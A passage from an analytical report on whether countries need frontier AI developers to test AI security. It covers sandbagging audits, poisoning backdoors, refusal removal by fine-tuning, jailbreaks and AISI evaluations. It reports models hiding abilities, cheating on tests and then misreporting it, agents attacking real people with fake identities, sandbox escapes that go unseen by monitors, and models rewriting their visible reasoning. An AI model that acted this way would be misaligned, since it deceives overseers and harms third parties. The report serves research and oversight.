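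Without training, the testers judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and were confident that one of the two sandbagging models was the only one fit to deploy. With training, they judged two correctly. They caught the sandbagging model they had previously endorsed and cleared one of the harmless models, but lost confidence in their earlier, correct suspicion of the other sandbagging model.

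An improvement from one to two out of five is weak evidence, especially since the testers had already spent 160 hours on the same models. The models' response to training is more informative, because training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full hidden ability of both sandbagging models. The testers ran out of time before they could try this on the hacking exercises in which the second model underperformed, but later analysis showed that they would probably have caught the sandbagging if they had.

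The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a rise in the score does not prove that a model was hiding anything. This matters less for a security assessment, because an assessor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one.

Demonstrations of correct answers have to come from the right kind of task. Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations did not work when they came from tasks on which the model already performed normally. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, an earlier paper from 2024, reports more hopeful results. A few good demonstrations often recovered a hidden ability, even when they came from a restricted area. Testers who have no demonstrations but can recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.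 In the 2024 experiments, this was somewhat less reliable than using demonstrations.

Testers therefore need a source of correct answers to the hardest questions. Taylor and colleagues got correct answers from a stronger model, but testers examining the world's strongest model don't have that option. They would need a skilled hacker or virologist, and a country can have those without having any AI developers.

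Newer methods may make training less necessary. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one that compares a model's internal activity when it answers normally with its activity when the tester supplies the opening words of the answer. The tester uses the differences to find the parts of the network to change. This requires no demonstrations or training, but it does require access to the model's internals.

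Testers can use these methods only if a developer lets them. The AI Security Institute has said that good testing requires a version of the model that does not refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and a service for fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further). It also wanted regular technical discussions, including about elicitation, with the company staff who knew the model best. That request somewhat supports the claim about builders, because even a well-staffed institute thought that developers knew things it did not. But the institute expected to learn those things by talking to developers, much as Collins learned his physics through conversation.

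Testers often get much less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. It reports that the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 160 person-hours in the sandbagging game equal a 40-hour week for four people, and those testers failed even with the model's weights. The paper also points out that a developer can let outsiders fine-tune a model or examine its internals through a controlled service without giving them the files. Fear of theft is therefore not a sufficient reason for a company to refuse such access.

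### Fine-tuning with a developer's resources

Bringing back a model's hidden ability may take one example, but giving it new abilities takes much more. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch.

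They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to improve it at biology and hacking. The resulting model did better on many biology tests but still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold, except on one biology test, where it led by one point. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

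This is the best experimental evidence that builders have an advantage. Wallace and colleagues used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls this software "field-leading". Testers with poorer software would probably have produced a weaker model and might have thought the release safer than it was. Nobody knows how large the difference would have been, because Wallace and colleagues did not compare their methods with what outsiders could do.

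SecureBio, a non-profit outside the company that works on biological risks, ran further tests on the strengthened model. It found the model about as capable as o3 and three to five points better than a leading Chinese open-weight model that could search the web. Outsiders can therefore test a model even when the developer does the training, but they can't easily tell whether a developer that wants to release its model has tried as hard as it could to make it dangerous.

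Wallace and colleagues did not give rival companies' open-weight models the same treatment, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. A public institute could do that work without anyone's permission if it had the money and enough skill in reinforcement learning.

### Questions that require training from scratch

Fine-tuning shows what someone can do to a finished model, but not how the original training data made the model dangerous. A controlled test of that requires several models that differ only in their training data.

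Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text an attacker must add to a model's training data to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not.

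Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. For the largest model in this study, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training data. An assessor should therefore not assume that training on an enormous amount of text makes a model safe from tampering.

Javier Rando, of Anthropic and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, designed and ran the training from scratch, with advice from two colleagues at Anthropic. But the experiments that suggested the main idea came from Ed Chapman of Britain's Alan Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute. Alexandra Souly, also of the AI Security Institute, did most of the remaining experiments with models that others had already trained.

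One of these was Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers have published their code and copies of the model from different points in its training. Souly and colleagues took a copy from halfway through, continued the training with poisoned documents added, and found the same pattern. Researchers who had built no frontier model could therefore come up with the idea and check much of it on public models. The most convincing test still required training models from scratch.

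That person does not have to work for a frontier developer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data would make an open-weight model safer. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led the training, and Stephen Casper of the AI Security Institute led the attempts to defeat the protection. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on all the data and some on data without documents related to biological threats.

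Most safeguards on open-weight models fail after a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of relevant biology, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood the combination of further training and dangerous information in the prompt.

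The project also found a flaw in a widely used test of dangerous biological knowledge. Each question has four answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Three existing models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. Finding this flaw required no model training, and it would change how much weight a careful assessor gives to a developer's score on that test.

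### What one of these models costs

Researchers estimate the computation needed for training with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four to work out how to adjust its weights. The largest models in the poisoning study had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens:

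6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

That is about 5,000 times less than 10²⁶, the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use for a frontier developer.

GPUs are the chips that do most AI training. If an H100, an Nvidia GPU, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then 2 × 10²² operations take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 14,000 GPU-hours. *Deep Ignorance* supports this assumed speed. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, which gives 2.3 × 10²² operations. O'Brien and colleagues report that each model took 15,632 GPU-hours to train, so each chip did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. They measured a higher speed of 5.58 × 10¹⁴, probably because the chips also did work that the simple rule leaves out.

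The price of renting an H100 rose this year from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its rate to $4.50 on 1 October. At $3 to $4.50 an hour, training the 13-billion-parameter model once would cost between $42,000 and $63,000.

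An experiment requires training more than one model. Souly and colleagues used eight combinations of model size and amount of data, each with three different numbers of poisoned documents, and trained each version three times. Under the same rule, training all 72 models took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, or 175,000 GPU-hours, which would cost between $525,000 and $790,000 today. O'Brien and colleagues paid a similar amount, $476,000, under a contract that covered all their training from scratch.

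A single run of 10²⁶ operations would cost between $210 million and $310 million at these prices. This comparison is rough because a frontier developer would use newer chips and pay different rates. None of these figures include salaries. Still, a country could repeat the entire poisoning study with about one four-hundredth of the computation needed for a single run at the threshold.

### Whether small models predict large ones

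Cheap experiments help a country only if their results also hold for the models its hospitals and banks use. The poisoning study gives some reason for hope, because the number of poisoned documents needed for the attack stayed the same while training computation rose about 470-fold, from the standard 600-million-parameter run to the 13-billion-parameter one. But reaching 10²⁶ operations would take a further 5,000-fold increase, larger than the whole range Souly and colleagues tested.

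Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the further training developers do before release. In their Pythia experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The backdoors they studied were also simple, such as making the model produce gibberish or switch from English to German. Making an agent steal passwords in one particular situation might take many more poisoned documents.

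OpenAI's work on gpt-oss provides a partial test of data filtering. The company had cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, but not before training o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests and found that they did about equally well on biology, which suggests that halving the datasets made no substantial difference.

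This result may not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two treatments were very different. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of keywords that caught about 98% of the relevant documents in their tests. A model will probably still learn a fact that appears in hundreds of documents if half of them are removed, but it may not if nearly all are removed. Wallace and colleagues also compared two existing OpenAI models, which must have differed in other ways. A proper test would have required a second gpt-oss trained on the full data.

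Auditing games have a different weakness, because someone planted the faults. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the training used to plant a fault may leave traces that make it easier to find than one that arose by accident. Taylor and colleagues think planted faults could be either easier or harder to find, since a model that reasons in writing about underperforming might reveal what it is doing.

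Small experiments are therefore more useful for identifying possible security problems than for showing that a model is secure. If an attack works on models of many sizes, assessors have good reason to ask how a frontier developer guards against it. But when a defence works on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, assessors still need evidence that it works on the model they are judging.

### Which tasks need which skills

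The experiments suggest the following order, from the tasks that need least training skill to those that need most.

| Task | Training skill | Access and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Running question sets, trying prompts, reading transcripts, finding faults in tests | None | Black-box access, preferably to a version that does not refuse |
| Reading or altering a model's internal activity | None, but a good knowledge of how models work | The weights or a controlled service |
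| Restoring hidden abilities, removing refusals, making practice models | Fine-tuning | The weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Estimating how dangerous a rich attacker could make an open-weight model | Large-scale reinforcement learning | The weights, expert data and possibly millions of dollars |
| Learning how training data create or prevent dangers | Sub-frontier training | Public data and roughly half a million dollars or more |
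| Testing those effects at full scale | A frontier developer's skills | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

Testers can fine-tune a model fairly cheaply. In *Deep Ignorance*, the longest attempts to put dangerous knowledge back into a model took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer Nvidia chip. At Nebius's October rate of $5.40 an hour, they would cost less than $200. When testers cannot fine-tune a closed model, it is probably because its developer has not let them.

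Reinforcement learning at OpenAI's scale is harder to classify. It doesn't require training a model from scratch, so a country could in principle learn it on open-weight models. But it is also what frontier developers practice most from day to day, and an institute whose methods fall behind will underestimate what attackers can do. A government that hires a few people from frontier developers would probably benefit most from their experience with reinforcement learning.

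Searching a frontier model's training data for signs of tampering doesn't fit neatly into the table because it takes no unusual skill at training models, but only the developer has the data. A country that built its own frontier model could search that model's data. It would still need foreign companies' permission to search the data behind the American and Chinese models its people use.

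## The record of testers who build no frontier models

None of these experiments compared builders with outsiders, so the next best evidence is what outside testers have found in real models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) trains no frontier models but has tested them since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems. Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit research group, also test models they did not build.

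### Measuring what a model can do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. A New York Times feature in The Indian Express reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement.

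AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of hacking test. In capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each of those tasks isolates one skill, but a real attack involves dozens of steps in sequence, so AISI had also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

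Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. By May a newer version of Mythos had captured the network in six attempts out of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), but chance could easily explain that difference. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, in three attempts out of ten. This is better evidence of progress, because the earlier version had failed that test in April.

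AISI had warned against reading too much into the April failure. Mythos had got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower made up of ordinary office computers, so the result was weak evidence of its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's testers could recognise that the low score was misleading because they knew their own test, although engineers are supposed to gain that kind of judgement from watching training runs go wrong. The testers also pointed out that their simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Mythos had shown only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

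The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that AISI's analysis supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Outside confirmation was useful to governments with no access to the model, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models seeming powerful. But AISI was checking claims Anthropic had already made, which is easier than finding something the developer has missed.

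It is harder to know how much of a model's ability AISI's tests failed to bring out. AISI let Mythos use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on the simulated networks, and the model was still making progress at that limit. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports that AISI warned in July that lower-budget tests may understate what models can do. Better testing methods also help. In an earlier experiment, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave to one leading model, and its success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. Their best setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed.

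They achieved this without training a model, so people can learn at least part of elicitation by testing. The improvement also means AISI's scores before those two weeks were too low, and a developer's engineers might have raised them further. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

METR supplied one of AISI's main measures, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's figure for software engineering was 4.2 months. The two groups used different tasks, which makes the agreement more convincing, but they used the same method and could share its errors. AISI's own estimate in November 2025 had been eight months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster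 trend and solved nearly all the longest tasks in the set, leaving AISI little room to measure further improvement. An institute therefore has to keep designing harder tasks, which takes good hackers more than people who have trained models.

Biology tests also depend on knowledge from outside AI. In an AISI study of people without a scientific background, those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment compared with those who had only the internet (reported interval 2.8 to 7.9, probably at the 95% level). AISI also scored laboratory instructions written by models and had some of them tried in a real laboratory to check the scores. A country with good biologists could run such a study if it could get a version of the model that did not refuse to help.

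### Breaking safeguards

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, and a universal jailbreak works for many different dangerous requests. AISI's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. This is strong evidence of skill because a successful attack proves that the flaw exists. The jailbroken models' answers were also almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

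The best-protected systems have become harder for testers to break. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a method that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. Basic attacks still worked on other recent systems. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and concluded that resistance depended on how much effort the developer had put into the model's defences.

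Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attack team, did not come from a frontier developer. According to the Indian Express article, he joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The article also mentions academics in Italy who got bomb-related instructions from a model by writing their request in verse. People outside frontier developers can therefore find real flaws, although one successful trick is a much smaller achievement than a universal jailbreak.

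Some testers have failed to break newer models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably break each of four leading models, which FAR.AI tested in July. None of FAR.AI's attacks broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. FAR.AI did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

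As safeguards improve, more testers will find no flaws. A government can then no longer judge them by the flaws they find, because a report of no flaws could mean either that the model is secure or that the team is incompetent. It could check its testers on models with planted faults, such as those that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

### Comparing open-weight models with the frontier

Any country can test an open-weight model without permission, but to understand the result it also needs to know what the best closed models can do.

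AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how many months open models trail closed ones. AISI gave both kinds of model the same 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, then matched each open model with a frontier model that had done about as well and compared their release dates. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

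That range is too favourable to DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the two open models. It was five months behind on the 70 tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

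The tests were cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small country could easily afford ten attempts with the most expensive model, which would cost less than $1,000, but it would also need experts to build the simulated network and make sense of what the model did there.

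In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model came out. One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

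On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It captured the whole network once in ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks and that Moonshot later released the weights. The agencies called their assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

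The comparison also depended on special access to the American models, which AISI and CAISI ran with some of their safeguards disabled so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A country without that access could have tested Kimi K3 just as well, but it would have had to compare it with public American models that refuse many hacking requests. It might then have concluded that Kimi K3 was close to the frontier when it was far behind.

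### Cheating, escapes and hidden reasoning

Testers can also overestimate a model if it cheats. In July 2026 AISI examined 475 test runs for each of five models and found that all five had broken the rules of its hacking exercises. The models looked up answers online, attacked systems outside the exercise and probed the marking software. They cheated in between 7.8% of runs (Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The article adds that cheating also badly compromised METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

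Asking the models about their cheating didn't reliably reveal it. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that their answers identified what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI instead used an AI monitor along with people who read the records, and it warned that the monitor may have missed some cases.

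Later that month, AISI failed to contain the agents it was testing. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with access to the open internet and some safeguards switched off. AISI acknowledges in its *Incident Report* that agents took action against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026). In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. On 28 July, three days after the runs began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and they contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

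A tester has to be good at containment as well as at finding flaws, and AISI's containment was inadequate. Experience building frontier models probably would not have prevented this, since OpenAI lost control of agents in its own tests the same month.

AISI then investigated why the agents had done it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

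Anthropic investigated too, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. A developer has an advantage in answering that question because it knows what it changed in training, but it also has a motive to believe that the change worked.

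A common way to supervise an AI agent is to have another model read its actions, its written reasoning or both. In May, AISI warned that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) followed up with results from AISI's tests of unreleased models. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

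凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures from two AISI tests. The first used mathematics problems to measure how much a model could work out without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model. In the second, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

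The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The version AISI tested also lacked its usual protections, so the figure does not measure how often the public version would escape. The monitor still caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

The developers found the same trend. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI tested whether models could alter their written reasoning on request. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned of the problem in May, and its measurements agree with the developers', though it needed unreleased models to make them. This suggests that outsiders can understand models without building them, even on a subject like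 how a model reasons, which depends heavily on its training.

### What developers and governments did about it

AISI passes the jailbreaks it finds to the companies, and Davies told the New York Times that the companies try to fix the problems and report back. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. In March, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer to Parliament that AISI's tests had identified a large number of vulnerabilities (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

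It's hard to tell how often this led to a fix. AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders can't compare the flaws it reported with the changes developers made. The time needed to break a leading system rose from ten minutes to seven hours after several companies added new protections. AISI's reports may have contributed, but the companies also search for jailbreaks themselves. AISI can't force a company to fix anything or even to submit a model, and for 17 days this autumn it lost early access to new American models at the White House's request.

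Its influence on governments is easier to trace. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from AISI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI warned in the letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was highly uncertain about this. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street announced a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and a plan to seek an agreement among the G20 countries.

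Other governments have copied AISI's methods. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. Several national institutes and testers in the United States use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. This shows that other testers find AISI's work useful, and their judgment is some evidence of its quality because they can check the software themselves. A prime minister's confidence is weaker evidence because he probably can't judge technical work.

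### Where the testers got their skill

Britain has no British-owned frontier developer, so the record of its AI Security Institute (AISI) is strong evidence against the view that a country needs one to test AI well. It is much weaker evidence against the more modest view that testers need colleagues who have worked at a frontier developer, because AISI hired such people from the start. By February 2024, three months after its launch, AISI had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 researchers. Its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the staff included experts "with direct experience of the frontiers of AI".

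Being in London makes it easier for AISI to hire from AI developers, because DeepMind and other AI laboratories have offices there and engineers can change jobs without moving house. AISI has a research agreement with DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also describe a group of organisations that has formed around AISI, including Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Testers in London can keep up with the field through conversation. Apollo benefits from the same surroundings, so its work is no better than AISI's as a test of the claim that a country must build advanced AI to judge whether AI is secure.

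It is less clear how much the AI Security Institute (AISI) learns from the developers. AISI advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models. Both could be true if the companies discuss safeguards and testing with AISI but keep their training methods secret.

AISI's roughly 100 employees also came from universities and the intelligence agencies. Its hacking tests may draw more on expertise from GCHQ, where its interim director used to work, than on that of anyone who has trained a model. That would weaken the claim that judging AI security requires building advanced AI, but it would not help a country that has neither a frontier developer nor a strong signals intelligence agency.

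AISI could test this by giving the same model to two of its teams, only one of which included people from frontier developers. If both found the same flaws, a country could worry less about hiring from developers. Differences in how the teams elicited the model's capabilities would be especially informative.

Such people are hard to keep, even in London. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up packages worth millions at AI companies. Some call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. AISI can hire replacements from nearby companies and universities, and they bring more recent knowledge. A small country that persuaded two or three engineers to come home from California might lose all its capacity for advanced testing when they left.

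Such a country can still do some of what AISI does. It can use Inspect, run public benchmarks on open-weight models and have its own security researchers attack the systems it plans to buy. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. But AISI has staff who used to work for AI developers, support from a large intelligence agency and early access to models, so its success doesn't show how well a team could work without them. Institutes in countries with fewer of these advantages are a better test.

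## National AI security institutes compared

If judging AI depended on building it, we would expect the best testing institutes to be in the countries with the best developers. An international network of institutes was launched in 2024. CEPA lists its ten founding members and four institutes that governments have set up since, in Germany, Brazil, Israel and China. The network has published reports on three rounds of joint tests, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses them to record what each member did.

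The table covers eleven countries and bodies. "Not found" marks a figure or an agreement that may well exist.

| Body | Yearly budget and staff | Access before release | Published tests | Developers at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISI) | $10m, or $15m with a loan; about 30 staff | Voluntary agreements, including with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Few since June 2026 | Most frontier developers |
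| Britain (AISI) | About £66m; about 100 staff | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Many, including of Mythos Preview | Google DeepMind, which is American-owned |
| EU (AI Office) | Not found | Legal power to demand access | Ran tests in one joint exercise | Mistral AI, below the frontier |
| France | Not found | Not found | Ran tests in one joint exercise | Mistral AI, below the frontier |
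| Japan | Not found | Not found | Ran tests in one joint exercise | None at the frontier |
| Singapore | Not found | Not found | Ran tests in all three joint exercises | None at the frontier |
| South Korea | Not found | Not found | Ran tests in one joint exercise | None at the frontier |
| Canada | Not found | Not found | Translated and analysed in two joint exercises | Cohere, below the frontier |
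| Australia | Not found | Not found | Ran tests in two joint exercises | None at the frontier |
| India | Institute not running in October 2026 | None | None | Twelve state-backed teams, none at the frontier |
| China | Not found | Not found | Not found | Several leading developers |

### The United States and Britain

The United States has most of the world's frontier developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models. Its institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings its yearly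 total to about $15 million. Britain's institute has about £66 million a year, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint.

Journalists disagree about the gap between the British and American budgets because only some of them count the loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) excludes it and puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes it and reports that Britain has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

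The Institute for Progress estimated in May 2026 that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all its work under the government's AI plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. Most of that money would go on people. The estimate includes about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, and adds 8% for computing. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people if CAISI bought nothing else. The White House has asked for $27 million for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, thinks it needs about $100 million.

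CAISI seems to have both skill and access. Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's staff some of the best technical talent in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning OpenAI's models. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none. But another government agency, which helps defend America's critical infrastructure against hackers, still could not use Mythos weeks after Anthropic announced it.

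CAISI's independence is in more doubt. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and Transformer links this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, although CAISI's joint report with Britain on the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that hosts AI developers may want them to beat foreign rivals, but it may also quarrel with them. Either could affect its testers, and Britain has less at stake in how an American model performs.

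Transformer also points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about the institutes' relative skill, because CAISI has far fewer people to look for flaws and does some of its testing in classified settings, so its findings may never appear in public documents.

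A country with its own AI developers should find it easier to recruit from them, but its government still has to compete with their pay. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to bring them in for "tours of duty", a phrase some AISI staff also use.

### The joint tests

The joint exercises help separate skill from access because most of the models were open-weight, so any member could have run them.

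In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on school mathematics problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams then compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had used different methods to pick the final answer out of the model's text and set different limits on how long it could reason. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. As in AISI's test of Mythos on industrial equipment, the testers recognised that a score was misleading, this time by comparing their work.

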